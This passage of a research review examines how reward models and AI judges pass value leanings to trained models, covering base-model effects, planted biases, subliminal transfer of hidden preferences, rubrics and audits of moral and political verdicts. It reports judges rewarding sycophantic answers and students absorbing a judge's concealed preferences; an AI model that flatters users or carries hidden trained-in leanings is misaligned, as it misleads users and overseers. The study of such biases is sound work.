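The public reward models might still differ because their developers trained them differently. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own in pairs, with one model starting from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and the other from that of Llama 3.2 3B. Within each pair, they kept the preference data, learning rate, number of passes and all other settings the same. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons in the public Skywork dataset. Other pairs learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback. The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on it.

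In the Skywork run, training on the same data brought the two reward models' rankings closer together but did not make them match. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies, and then stayed about the same until training ended after more than 9,500 steps. The models also moved towards each other on individual words. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "compromises" and lowered those for "accuracy" and "decision".

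More data reduced the final gap, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Overcoming the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than the whole Skywork dataset, which its creators used to train some of the best-ranked public reward models.

The threshold of 100,000 comparisons isn't general, though. When the researchers added a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, its reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma's. The gap between it and the Llama-based model didn't narrow during the Skywork run, even after 106,000 comparisons. They also found a large gap between two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, that another team had trained on over 630,000 comparisons. That team had used a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, to preserve the base model's ability to write text. The regulariser may also have preserved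 some of the base model's values. Nobody has isolated its effect here, so these two models show only that training on a large dataset doesn't guarantee that the lean will disappear.

Christian and colleagues fixed the random seed and report one trained model for each base and amount of data, so their runs don't show how much the gap would vary by chance. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did vary the seed in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a study of cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate". They trained two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination. Over 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. Changing the seed had only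 a small effect, which offers some reassurance about Christian and colleagues' result. Cognitive biases are not values, but this study also separates the effects of pretraining and later training, and its results also point to pretraining.

### Why preference data may leave values alone

Tens of thousands of human preferences don't determine whether a reward model ranks love above freedom. One likely reason is that most of those preferences have nothing to do with either value. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. If both answers express the same values and differ only in accuracy or clarity, the comparison does little to change how the model ranks values.

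*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for this in models that write answers. The researchers asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at different points in training. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral. The study therefore also relies on a model as judge, but two of the researchers checked 100 replies and agreed with 92% of its labels. Training on standard preference data, in which the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stances, changed the models' stances little. When the researchers built a dataset whose paired answers differed in stance, training on it could change the models' stances.

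If reward models behave the same way, the content of the comparisons matters more than their number. A developer might correct a lean towards communion more effectively with a few thousand comparisons that pit communion against agency than with another 100,000 general ones. Christian and colleagues didn't test this, and it seems an obvious next experiment.

The same study also found that the largest changes in stance came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from examples of good replies, and that they came early. Training a small Llama 3 model on one set of examples raised its share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on another set left that share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive replies by 15 points. So one base model can end up with different political stances depending on its instruction data. The difference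 in agency and communion was present before instruction tuning and remained after it, so the two results are compatible, but together they suggest that the base model matters more for some values than for others.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, compared the influence of the base model and the preference data directly. They used a task from research on politeness. Someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the model has to choose what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". A theory from cognitive science treats the choice as a compromise between three goals:

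U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

U_inf is high when the remark tells the baker how good the cake really was, and U_soc is high when it makes the baker feel good. U_pre is high when the remark gives the impression the speaker wants to make, such as being honest or kind. Each ω is the weight of one goal, and the researchers estimated the weights from the model's choices.

They measured these weights repeatedly while training two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, on two preference datasets with two training methods, for eight combinations in all. The weights moved most in the first quarter of training. As one would expect, a dataset about following instructions and telling the truth (UltraFeedback) increased the weight on information, and one about being helpful and harmless (Anthropic's HH-RLHF) increased the weight on the baker's feelings. But with either dataset,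 Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, and the two models' overall profiles didn't converge.

The one exception involved φ, the balance between being informative and being kind that the speaker wants to project. With one training method, the estimated φ ended up at about 0.7 for both models and both datasets. That method trains on a reward model's scores, and all four runs used the same reward model, the Llama-based ArmoRM, which may explain the similar values. But ArmoRM had learned from parts of the same two datasets, so its base model isn't necessarily the cause.

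Murthy and colleagues measured the models being trained, and Christian and colleagues measured the reward models that score outputs. So the base model appears to matter for both π₀ and r in the formula for reward training.

### How far the result extends

In practice, reward models score whole answers, so the leanings found with single words may not carry over. Christian and colleagues cite the 2025 study, which searched for longer answers by swapping tokens to raise the score. On a prompt about the greatest thing ever, a reward model gave very high scores to "LIFE" and "LOVE" with some formatting marks around them, much as in the one-token search. This suggests that the words it scores highest stay the same in slightly longer answers. But the searches for two- and three-token answers used only one Gemma-based model, so they can't show whether reward models built on Llama and Gemma would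 still differ on a paragraph of advice.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used more natural material and a wider range of values. Elle had seven open reward models score the answer options for 493 questions from American opinion surveys, then compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of respondents. Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the model. In a second dataset, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of this range may come from the method, which turns raw scores into percentages, so a model whose scores are close together seems to have almost evenly divided opinions, whichever answer it ranks first. The seven models also differed in their training data, so the base model is only one possible cause of the differences.

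Elle's other main result is that the models mostly matched the same groups' opinions best and worst, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. This is surprising given the left-leaning bias that Fulay and colleagues found, especially since two of their three public reward models were also among Elle's seven. Both results can be true, because preferring left-leaning slogans is different from matching a group's survey answers, and the description of a model's values can depend a lot on which of these a test measures.

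The 2025 study provides evidence on leanings that Llama and Gemma share. It compared the ten reward models with EloEverything, a website where over 12,000 visitors had chosen between pairs of items from Wikipedia. The reward models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.55 on average, but with the visitors' rankings at only 0.29. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the models' average rank for it was about 6,600th. The visitors were volunteers who don't represent any population, so the 0.29 correlation doesn't measure how far the models are from people in general. Still, sampling can't easily explain a gap of over 6,000 places, and the models' average bias on this item looks far more serious than the difference between agency and communion.

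The size and age of the models are another limit. The controlled runs used models with 2 and 3 billion parameters and low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The family difference appears in much larger language models too, but no experiment here shows whether 100,000 comparisons would overcome it in a reward model with 27 or 70 billion parameters. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 are also from 2024. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent reward models, including three from one training pipeline that used different Llama and Qwen base models. The direction and size of their length bias varied with the base model. All five models in the study preferred confident wrong answers to wrong answers stated with doubt. These biases concern the form of an answer, so they show only that modern training data hasn't made reward models interchangeable,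 not that newer reward models inherit values.

The narrow range of values tested is probably the biggest gap in the evidence about appraisers in running systems. Agency, communion and the moral foundations are broad categories, and the experiments used only questions about the best or worst thing in the world. A reward model that leans towards communion might also rate blunt messages as more hostile, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments had a model rate hostility or harm.

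Least is known about the closed models that most people use. Exhaustive token search needs a reward model's scores, and when Christian and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, no major laboratory had released a reward model. Murthy and colleagues tested closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the cake task, and found that those allowed to reason before answering projected more concern for information. This test measures only the finished model, so it can't show which stage of training its values came from. OpenAI has acknowledged on its alignment blog that reward models can pick up "labeling artifacts and unintended biases". The blog describes a search for written criteria that reproduce a reward model's choices as closely as possible, which could reveal a lean towards certain values. OpenAI would also have to train a second reward model on the same data from a different base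 model to find out whether the lean came from the base.

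## Training experiments: what a model learns from a biased judge

Reward models keep some of their base models' leanings. Users talk to a model trained on the reward model's scores, and that model may or may not pick up those leanings. In most experiments on this question, researchers plant a bias in the judge or its labels, so they know exactly what to look for in the trained model. A few experiments use a judge with only the leanings it already had. Planted biases are better for showing that a bias can pass from judge to model, but they are usually stronger or odder than anything a developer would meet in practice.

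### How a model trains on AI feedback

Training on AI feedback follows the same steps as training on human feedback, with a model in place of the human raters. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an AI system assessing the answers of the model being trained, and a reward model learning to predict those assessments. When a single AI labeller is used, its bias affects every label. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) warns that if the labeller's principles are flawed, the training will instil those flaws "consistently and efficiently".

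Developers often shorten this procedure. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each score r with the others:

advantage = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. As with a ranking, it makes no difference if the judge is equally harsh on every answer, but dividing by the standard deviation can make a small bias count as much as a large one. Suppose eight answers are equally good, four are cautious, and the judge scores the cautious ones 0.02 higher. The cautious answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, just as they would if the judge scored the cautious ones 0.2 higher. A small bias matters most when the answers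 are otherwise alike, because real differences in quality would dilute its effect.

### Biases that researchers planted

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, planted a gender bias in hiring advice. A language model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers were women and the other in one where at most 10% were. Only the person's name and pronouns varied. The model then judged which recommendation was better, and 52 to 58% of its preferences matched the gender stereotype, depending on the model. The researchers switched the remaining preferences to the stereotyped answer with a probability raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so that at the highest setting every label followed the stereotype.

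The researchers trained five public reward models on 400 of these labelled pairs, had each one pick the better answers in 1,000 new hiring cases, and then trained language models on the picks. The more biased the labels were, the more often the trained version of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, matched jobs to gender. Gemma and Qwen behaved similarly. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the biased training data covered only jobs.

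So a strong bias in the labels passes through a reward model into the trained model, and it can reach subjects that the labels didn't cover. The experiment is weaker evidence about small biases, because the planted bias was much stronger than the language models' own preferences, which were close to an even split.

How much of a bias a model learns also depends on the training method. Bhatia and colleagues, who had found that ordinary preference data hardly changes a model's stances, compared methods on data in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the labels favoured support, DPO raised a small Llama 3 model's share of supportive replies about immigration by 53 percentage points. SimPO, a related method that stops widening the gap between the two answers once the preferred one is far enough ahead, raised it by 15 points. PPO, which trains on a reward model's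 scores, left it unchanged. The researchers attribute the PPO result to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Weakening that penalty did let the stances change more, as the formula for reward training predicts.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the size of the bias as well as the training method. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and built training sets in which one group's answers made up between 0 and 100% of the examples. When models answered without reasoning first, all five sequences of training methods exaggerated the imbalance on the questions covered in training. If 70% of the training examples sided with one group, for instance, the model would side with that group more than 70% of the time. Sequences that ended in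 GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least, and reasoning before answering removed most of the exaggeration.

No judge took part in that experiment, but a judge that labels training data with a consistent lean would create the same kind of imbalance. The attempts to undo the lean are probably more useful to developers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought a Llama model back to roughly equal agreement with both parties. DPO on balanced data left the model close to where it had started, and a model with an extreme lean needed data with a clear majority of the opposite opinion. Some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore the balance with any mixture of opinions in the data. A developer who discovers a judge's lean after training therefore can't count on further training with a fair judge to correct the model.

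### Judges from a different family

Some evidence suggests that bias passes only between related models. It comes from research on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. If that were true, a developer could avoid the bias by choosing a judge from another family.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as a student and another as a judge. The student continued sequences of numbers, and the judge was told that it loved a certain animal. For each prompt, the judge labelled as preferred the sequence whose probability rose most when this instruction replaced a neutral one. Training on these labels made the student favour the judge's animal, and swapping the labels had the opposite effect. The result was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas.

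This labelling rule exaggerates the danger, because subtracting a neutral judge leaves little except the planted preference. In a similar setup, *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that what judges have in common makes up 96 to 99.6% of their effect. Kim and Choi therefore used the judge's full score, which is closer to normal practice. Small Llama and Qwen students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. For every run, they trained a second student from the same starting weights, with a judge that preferred a different animal. Any difference between the two students must come from chance or from the difference between their judges.

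The student picked up the judge's preference in 17 of the 48 versions of the experiment. Removing only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges eliminated the effect. The shifts were small. A shift of 0.035, well within the observed range, means that the relative probability of the two animal names differs by about 7% between the students. In several versions where these probabilities clearly shifted, the animals the student named hardly changed.

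Kim and Choi then used judges from the other model family. Those judges' scores still contained the animal preference, and training on them still changed the student, but they could not detect any transfer of the preference. Their explanation is that each model associates "elephant" with different strings, so the nonsense strings that a Qwen judge scores highly don't affect a Llama student's preference for elephants. A judge built on the same model as the student could also fail to pass on its preference if it had acquired that preference from different data. The protection therefore seems to come from a mismatch in these hidden associations, which is likely when the judge and student are from different families.

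Using a judge from a different model family than the student's is unlikely to help with a value bias that is visible in the answers. A judge that prefers cautious advice will reward it from any student that can write it. In the gender experiment, the reward models came from the Llama, Gemma 2 and DeBERTa families, and their planted bias still passed into GPT-OSS. Liu and colleagues also found transfer between families when a teacher model wrote the training answers. A Llama model with a planted bias answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. Llama, Qwen and OLMo students trained on those answers all moved towards its opinions, though Qwen moved the least. These students copied the teacher's answers, which carry far more information than a judge's score.

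Researchers planted all of these biases, so none of the experiments shows what would happen if a developer replaced an ordinary Qwen judge with an ordinary Llama one. Finding out would require training the same model twice, with judges from different families, and comparing the values of the two trained models. This would have been useful in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains a Qwen model to act as a caregiver using scores from a larger Qwen model, and raises the worry that the caregiver might learn the Qwen family's preferences in style. As a check, a DeepSeek model also scored the trained caregiver's answers. If the two judges agree, DeepSeek also rates those answers highly, but a caregiver trained on DeepSeek's scores might have learned to give quite different ones.

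### Leanings the judge already had

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model using the model itself as the judge, with no planted bias. They took 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels and had the model argue each one from five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. The model wrote eight arguments per prompt, compared every pair in both orders, and trained on its own verdicts. They hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also judge well.

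The judge had passed a reasonable test beforehand. On pairs of arguments written by people, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time when it reached a stable verdict, and 93.3% of the time when the raters' preference was strongest. Training on its verdicts nevertheless had mixed results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that change when the options switch places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
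| Disputes in which the model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accept the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables matched with the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but its judgment did not improve. Its language also became more decisive, with more "must" and "should" and less "because" and "though". The judge's preferences seem to explain much of this. About half of the consistent changes in style involved a feature clearly linked to the reward, and 82% of those moved in the direction the judge had rewarded.

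The model adopted its judge's preference about how certain a moral adviser should sound, which is partly a question of values. It didn't adopt one moral theory, since the same style appeared under all five ethical positions. The cause is less certain than in the experiments with planted biases, because De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues never trained against a separate, fixed judge. The shift could come from the model judging itself or from rewarding argument quality in general. The researchers also ran each version of the training only once, although the same gap between consistency and validity appeared in two variants, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning.

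Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, used a judge from a different family. Gemma and Llama models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored their moral reasoning from 0 to 4, and the reward combined this score with the game's payoff. Singh acknowledges that nobody had checked this judge against human moral judgments. Claude has its own moral assumptions, so training could move the players towards those assumptions and away from what people think while their scores kept rising.

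One of Singh's results looks like such a drift, but Claude's values are not a good explanation for it. The largest Gemma model's accuracy on a benchmark of everyday moral questions fell from 78.0% to 66.5% after training with Claude's scores. It also fell to 66.5% in a version of the training that rewarded moral actions in the game and left out the scores for reasoning.

Like Singh, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues left a gap in validation. They compared their judge with people, but only on arguments that people had written. No human assessed the trained model's arguments, where a judge's odd preferences would show up.

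### Rubrics as a remedy

When a judge gives only a single score, a developer can't see what it rewards. A rubric splits the score into separate criteria, each with its own weight, so the developer can look for an unwanted preference and change it before training.

Gaebler and colleagues built a rubric from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the document into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and the experiments used the 89 that mattered for the tasks at hand. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored answers on these criteria. Each model also read the full constitution and ranked the same answers by how well they followed it. The researchers then looked for weights w₁, w₂ and so on that best reproduced the rankings, with

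reward = w₁ × (score on criterion 1) + w₂ × (score on criterion 2) + …

and a higher reward giving an answer a better chance of coming first.

Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive. Other things being equal, its rankings favoured answers that shifted towards the user's opinion, although the constitution in its prompt discourages this. Qwen's weight was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. Nobody planted this preference, so it is the best evidence here that judges from different families can produce different rewards from the same written principles. The result needs some caution because this is one of 89 weights, and when criteria overlap, a single preference can be split among their weights. Gemma also did both the scoring and the ranking.

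The researchers then added a penalty for sycophancy, picked the answers that scored highest under the new reward, and fine-tuned the models on them. Afterward they asked each model to rate the same text twice, once as a user who liked it and once as a user who disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models, even for arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained even under strong penalties, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

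Changing the weights on political argument worked too. The rubric has one criterion for how fully an answer argues the liberal side and another for the conservative side, and the researchers moved the two weights in opposite directions:

new reward = old reward + (λ/2) × σ × (conservative score − liberal score)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the old reward over the available answers. At λ = 1, an answer that scores one level higher on the conservative criterion and one level lower on the liberal one gains one standard deviation of reward. The researchers varied λ from −3 to 3 and also tried extreme settings in which the political criteria took priority over everything else. They trained on 1,000 questions covering 18 political topics and held out seven other topics, including abortion, guns and climate.

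As λ rose, all three models' answers became more conservative, including on the unseen topics. Across the settings, the political leanings of Gemma and Qwen spanned at least the full range that the researchers found in a set of existing models. So a model can learn a general political lean from a judge that gives extra weight to one side's arguments, at least when the difference in weight is large. The procedure probably made this easier than usual, because the researchers had deliberately generated answers that argued strongly for one side or the other.

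The rubric helped with the planted gender bias in a different way. One criterion measures whether an answer would change if the person's gender were removed, but none measures which gender benefits. The rubric reward therefore had no direct way to learn "recommend nursing to women", and the trained models' recommendations stayed fairly stable however biased the labels were. The comparison with ordinary reward models isn't entirely even, because those learned from 400 hiring pairs alone, while the rubric's weights came from 200 hiring pairs plus 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks. The unaltered data may have contributed to the stability.

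A rubric can only control the behaviour it lists, so training may exploit anything it leaves out. Gaebler and colleagues' method gave little opportunity for this because it only picked from a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test because the model keeps writing new answers in search of a higher score. Changing the weight of one criterion can also affect other behaviour. Rewarding helpfulness more made answers to dangerous requests more harmful and moved some of the most conservative models in a liberal direction.

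A rubric also doesn't make up for a weak judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave rubrics written by a stronger model to judges that don't reason before scoring. Models trained with those judges still did poorly when the stronger model evaluated them. The study measured quality, not values, but a judge also has to score each criterion in a value rubric. If the judge is quicker than the developer to see "excessively harsh feedback" in blunt answers, its bias will enter through the scores, while the rubric's weights will still look reasonable.

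## Audits of verdicts on moral and political cases

Researchers planted most of the biases in the training experiments, so those experiments are weak evidence about the leanings of ordinary models. Audits are a more direct way to find those leanings. They compare several models' verdicts on the same cases with one another and with people's verdicts. In the most informative audits, researchers also change one feature of a case and leave the rest alone. If a model condemns an airstrike by one country and excuses the same airstrike by another, the country's name must have caused the change, unless the verdict would have changed anyway when the model judged the original case again.

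The direction of the changes matters as well as their number, because only a lopsided pattern is evidence of a tilt. Suppose an edit changes 20 verdicts in 100. If ten become harsher and ten milder, the model is unstable but doesn't lean either way. If 18 become harsher and two milder, the share of harsh verdicts rises by 16 points, and a controller that acts on them will intervene more often.

### People and models on everyday dilemmas

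On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict from their own lives and other users say who behaved badly. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from the forum along with 51,776 judgments by its users, about 32 per dilemma. They asked ten models for the same number of verdicts on each dilemma and measured the gap:

gap = |share of people who call the behaviour acceptable − share of the model's verdicts that do|

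The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Pooling the verdicts of all the models lowered the gap only to 0.22, so the models probably differ from people in similar directions. The gap was small where at least 90% of people agreed, but it rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the pool where people split almost evenly.

Some of that rise follows from the measure itself. Suppose people split 55 to 45 and a model always sides with the majority. Its gap is 0.45, although most of the forum shares its verdict. On a dilemma where 95% of people agree, the same model's gap is only 0.05. A judge with settled opinions can't reproduce a crowd's split, and nobody would expect one person to do so. Which side the models took is better evidence of a value bias. On the most divided dilemmas, even the best models often gave a single verdict nearly every time,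 usually "acceptable", and a judge that does this would pass behaviour that about half of the forum condemns.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation and sorted them into 60 groups. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the mentions in the models' explanations and 35.2% in people's. The models and people shared nine of their ten most common values. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some narrowing was to be expected, because thirty people differ more than thirty runs of one model, but that doesn't explain why autonomy in particular was so prominent.

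Another weakness of the comparison is that the forum's users judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten so that they couldn't simply recall the forum's verdict. If rewriting a dilemma changes a model's verdict, part of the gap comes from the rewriting.

### The same dilemma told differently

Rewriting a dilemma can change the verdict, and some kinds of rewriting change many verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum by having another model write 11 variants of each. Some variants changed a trivial detail such as the weather. Others retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. The rest added a remark that put the narrator in a better or worse light. In a separate test, the researchers kept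 the dilemmas unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs not unanimous) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
| Trivial details | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 |
| Explanation before verdict | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 |
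| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of trivial details as noise. That may be slightly too generous, because a single new run would differ from the majority of three runs less often than the top row suggests. The effect of point of view is clearly larger than noise. Retelling a story from a different point of view moved verdicts away from blaming one person and towards blaming both or neither. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and found the core conflict intact in all of them.

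A small change in wording can change a verdict. In one dilemma, the narrator's girlfriend asks for a cup of tea, and the narrator questions her choice because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming the narrator. Over the whole set, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Adding that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. That shift is easier to defend, since other people's opinions are at least some evidence.

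A model's verdict changed in only 8.9% of the variants when it had blamed the other person, but about half the time when it had blamed everyone or no one. The rates in the last three rows of the table are higher than they would be on the forum as a whole, because the researchers drew equal numbers of each type of verdict for that test, while on the forum the other person is usually the one at fault.

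The wording of the request also affected how lenient the models were. They blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when asked for a verdict, but in only 9.2% when given just the dilemma. Part of the drop occurred because a fifth of the free-form replies to unaltered dilemmas contained no verdict. The replies were also hard to classify, and two people who sorted a sample of them agreed on only 66%. But the drop is large enough to leave little doubt that the same model can be strict or lenient depending on the request.

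The form of the request can distort comparisons with people too. *MoReBench*, a benchmark of moral reasoning, scores models' free-form analyses against lists of considerations written by philosophers. On 100 of its cases, three leading models covered 68 to 72% of the lists. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked the same models to write lists like the philosophers', and coverage rose to 84 to 89%. Part of the apparent gap therefore came from setting people and models different tasks. But a list covers more ground than an essay, so the higher coverage doesn't prove that the models weigh the considerations as people do.

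### Who seems to be asking

In deployment, a model used as a judge often receives a whole conversation, which may include facts about the user that are irrelevant to the verdict. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, tested the effect of one such fact, the user's job. Each conversation began with four messages in which the user talked about their work, for example as a judge, debt collector or community organizer, without stating any moral opinion. The user then asked how wrong a single act was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The study used 20 jobs, ten acts (such as killing, cheating and breaking the law) and two models, with 30 repeats of each combination, for a total of 12,000 conversations.

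The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the ratings of each act the job accounts for:

η² = variation between jobs / (variation between jobs + variation within jobs)

For breaking the law, η² was 0.62 in GPT-4.1 mini and 0.31 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. By convention, values above 0.14 count as large, and 19 of the 20 combinations of model and act exceeded that. But η² can be high even when the ratings shift little, because a model that gives almost the same rating each time has little other variation. Gemini's ratings of killing stayed very close to 99.5 for every job, yet η² was 0.11.

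The average rating of breaking the law differed by 36 points in GPT-4.1 mini and 22 in Gemini between the jobs with the harshest and mildest ratings. Debt collectors and repossession agents tended to get harsher ratings of lawbreaking, and community organizers milder ones. The gaps between the harshest and mildest jobs are two to more than three times as large as the offset in the earlier threshold illustration, where a tenth of the scale nearly tripled the number of interventions. However, these gaps compare only the extremes, and both models are small and answered without reasoning first. Fourie and colleagues also had no neutral condition, because the models assumed some profession even when the user hadn't mentioned one. The experiment can therefore show that the job matters, but not which job gets the undistorted rating.

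### Judges from across the political spectrum

In political audits, models often write essays or advice, so researchers need a second model to score the text, and that judge may have a political lean of its own. Khetan and Khetan (2026) tried to balance the judges in *PoliticsBench* by using three models. In early tests, Grok 4.1 had given the most right-leaning answers, GPT-4.1 mini the most left-leaning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been near the middle. All three scored eight models' behaviour in 20 role-played scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work. They rated ten traits, five liberal and five conservative, and the ratings combined into a score from −100 (fully right-leaning) to +100 (fully left-leaning).

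The researchers tested the judges on three answers whose leanings they had fixed in advance. The judges' average scores were +50.1 for the left-leaning answer, −62.3 for the right-leaning one, and +15.5 for the deliberately balanced one. They hardly differed over the balanced answer (a standard deviation of 1.59), and their pairwise kappas in the main test ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. So three judges from different points on the spectrum agreed closely on a scale whose centre seems to be off by about 15 points, which kappa can't detect because the judges share the offset.

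The scale, rather than the judges' politics, may explain this result. It appears to count "nuanced pragmatism" as a liberal trait and "moral certainty" as a conservative one. A balanced answer is nuanced almost by definition, so a judge with no political lean could still give it liberal points. Testing the judges with a second scale would help separate the two explanations.

The offset affects whether Grok appears neutral. Seven of the eight models had average scores between +25 and +39. Grok's was −7.8, which Khetan and Khetan could not distinguish statistically from zero. If the true neutral point is +15.5, the seven still lean left, by 9 to 23 points, but Grok leans right by 23. However, a single balanced answer is weak evidence for such a correction. The correction would not change the order of the models, so ranking them is safer than saying which one is neutral.

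### Swapping the countries

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, compared each model with itself, which avoided the need for a neutral point. They wrote 61 scenarios about violations of international law, such as an army that abducts children and makes them fight. Each scenario had two versions, with the aggressor and the victim exchanged. Seven open-weight models analysed 800 pairs each. Claude Opus 4.5, which belongs to none of the tested families, then compared the two answers in each pair. It scored unequal treatment from 0 to 3 on five aspects, including loaded wording and the assignment of responsibility, for a maximum total of 15.

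Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers also measured the effect of changing only the prompt's opening line. For countries in conflict or political tension, this harmless edit produced an average score of 2.54, while swapping the countries in the same scenarios produced 3.78. The swap therefore added 1.24 points, and about two thirds of the apparent bias was ordinary variation. For fictional countries and pairs without a recent conflict, the swap added only 0.57.

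All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less equally than the control pairs, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. The two Qwen models had the largest differences, partly because they often called a scenario unrealistic when one country was the aggressor but not when the other was. Their scores were also 1.6 and 2.4 points higher on pairs involving China than on other pairs in conflict or tension. For every other model, this difference was at most 0.55. This looks like a bias specific to the Qwen family, though the audit can't show whether it comes from pretraining or from a later safety policy.

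As one of three checks on the judge, the researchers had GLM-4.7, a model from another family, score all the pairs again. It scored every model 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than the original judge did, but it ranked the models in almost the same order and led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. The offset would matter for a controller with a fixed threshold but would hardly affect a ranking of the models.

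For the second check, two people scored 50 pairs without seeing either judge's scores. Half the pairs were drawn at random, and on these Claude agreed with the two people almost as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa with them was 0.69 and theirs with each other was 0.81, weighted so that large disagreements count more. The other half were the pairs on which Claude and GLM-4.7 disagreed most. On these, Claude's kappa with the two people was only 0.24, while theirs with each other was 0.67.

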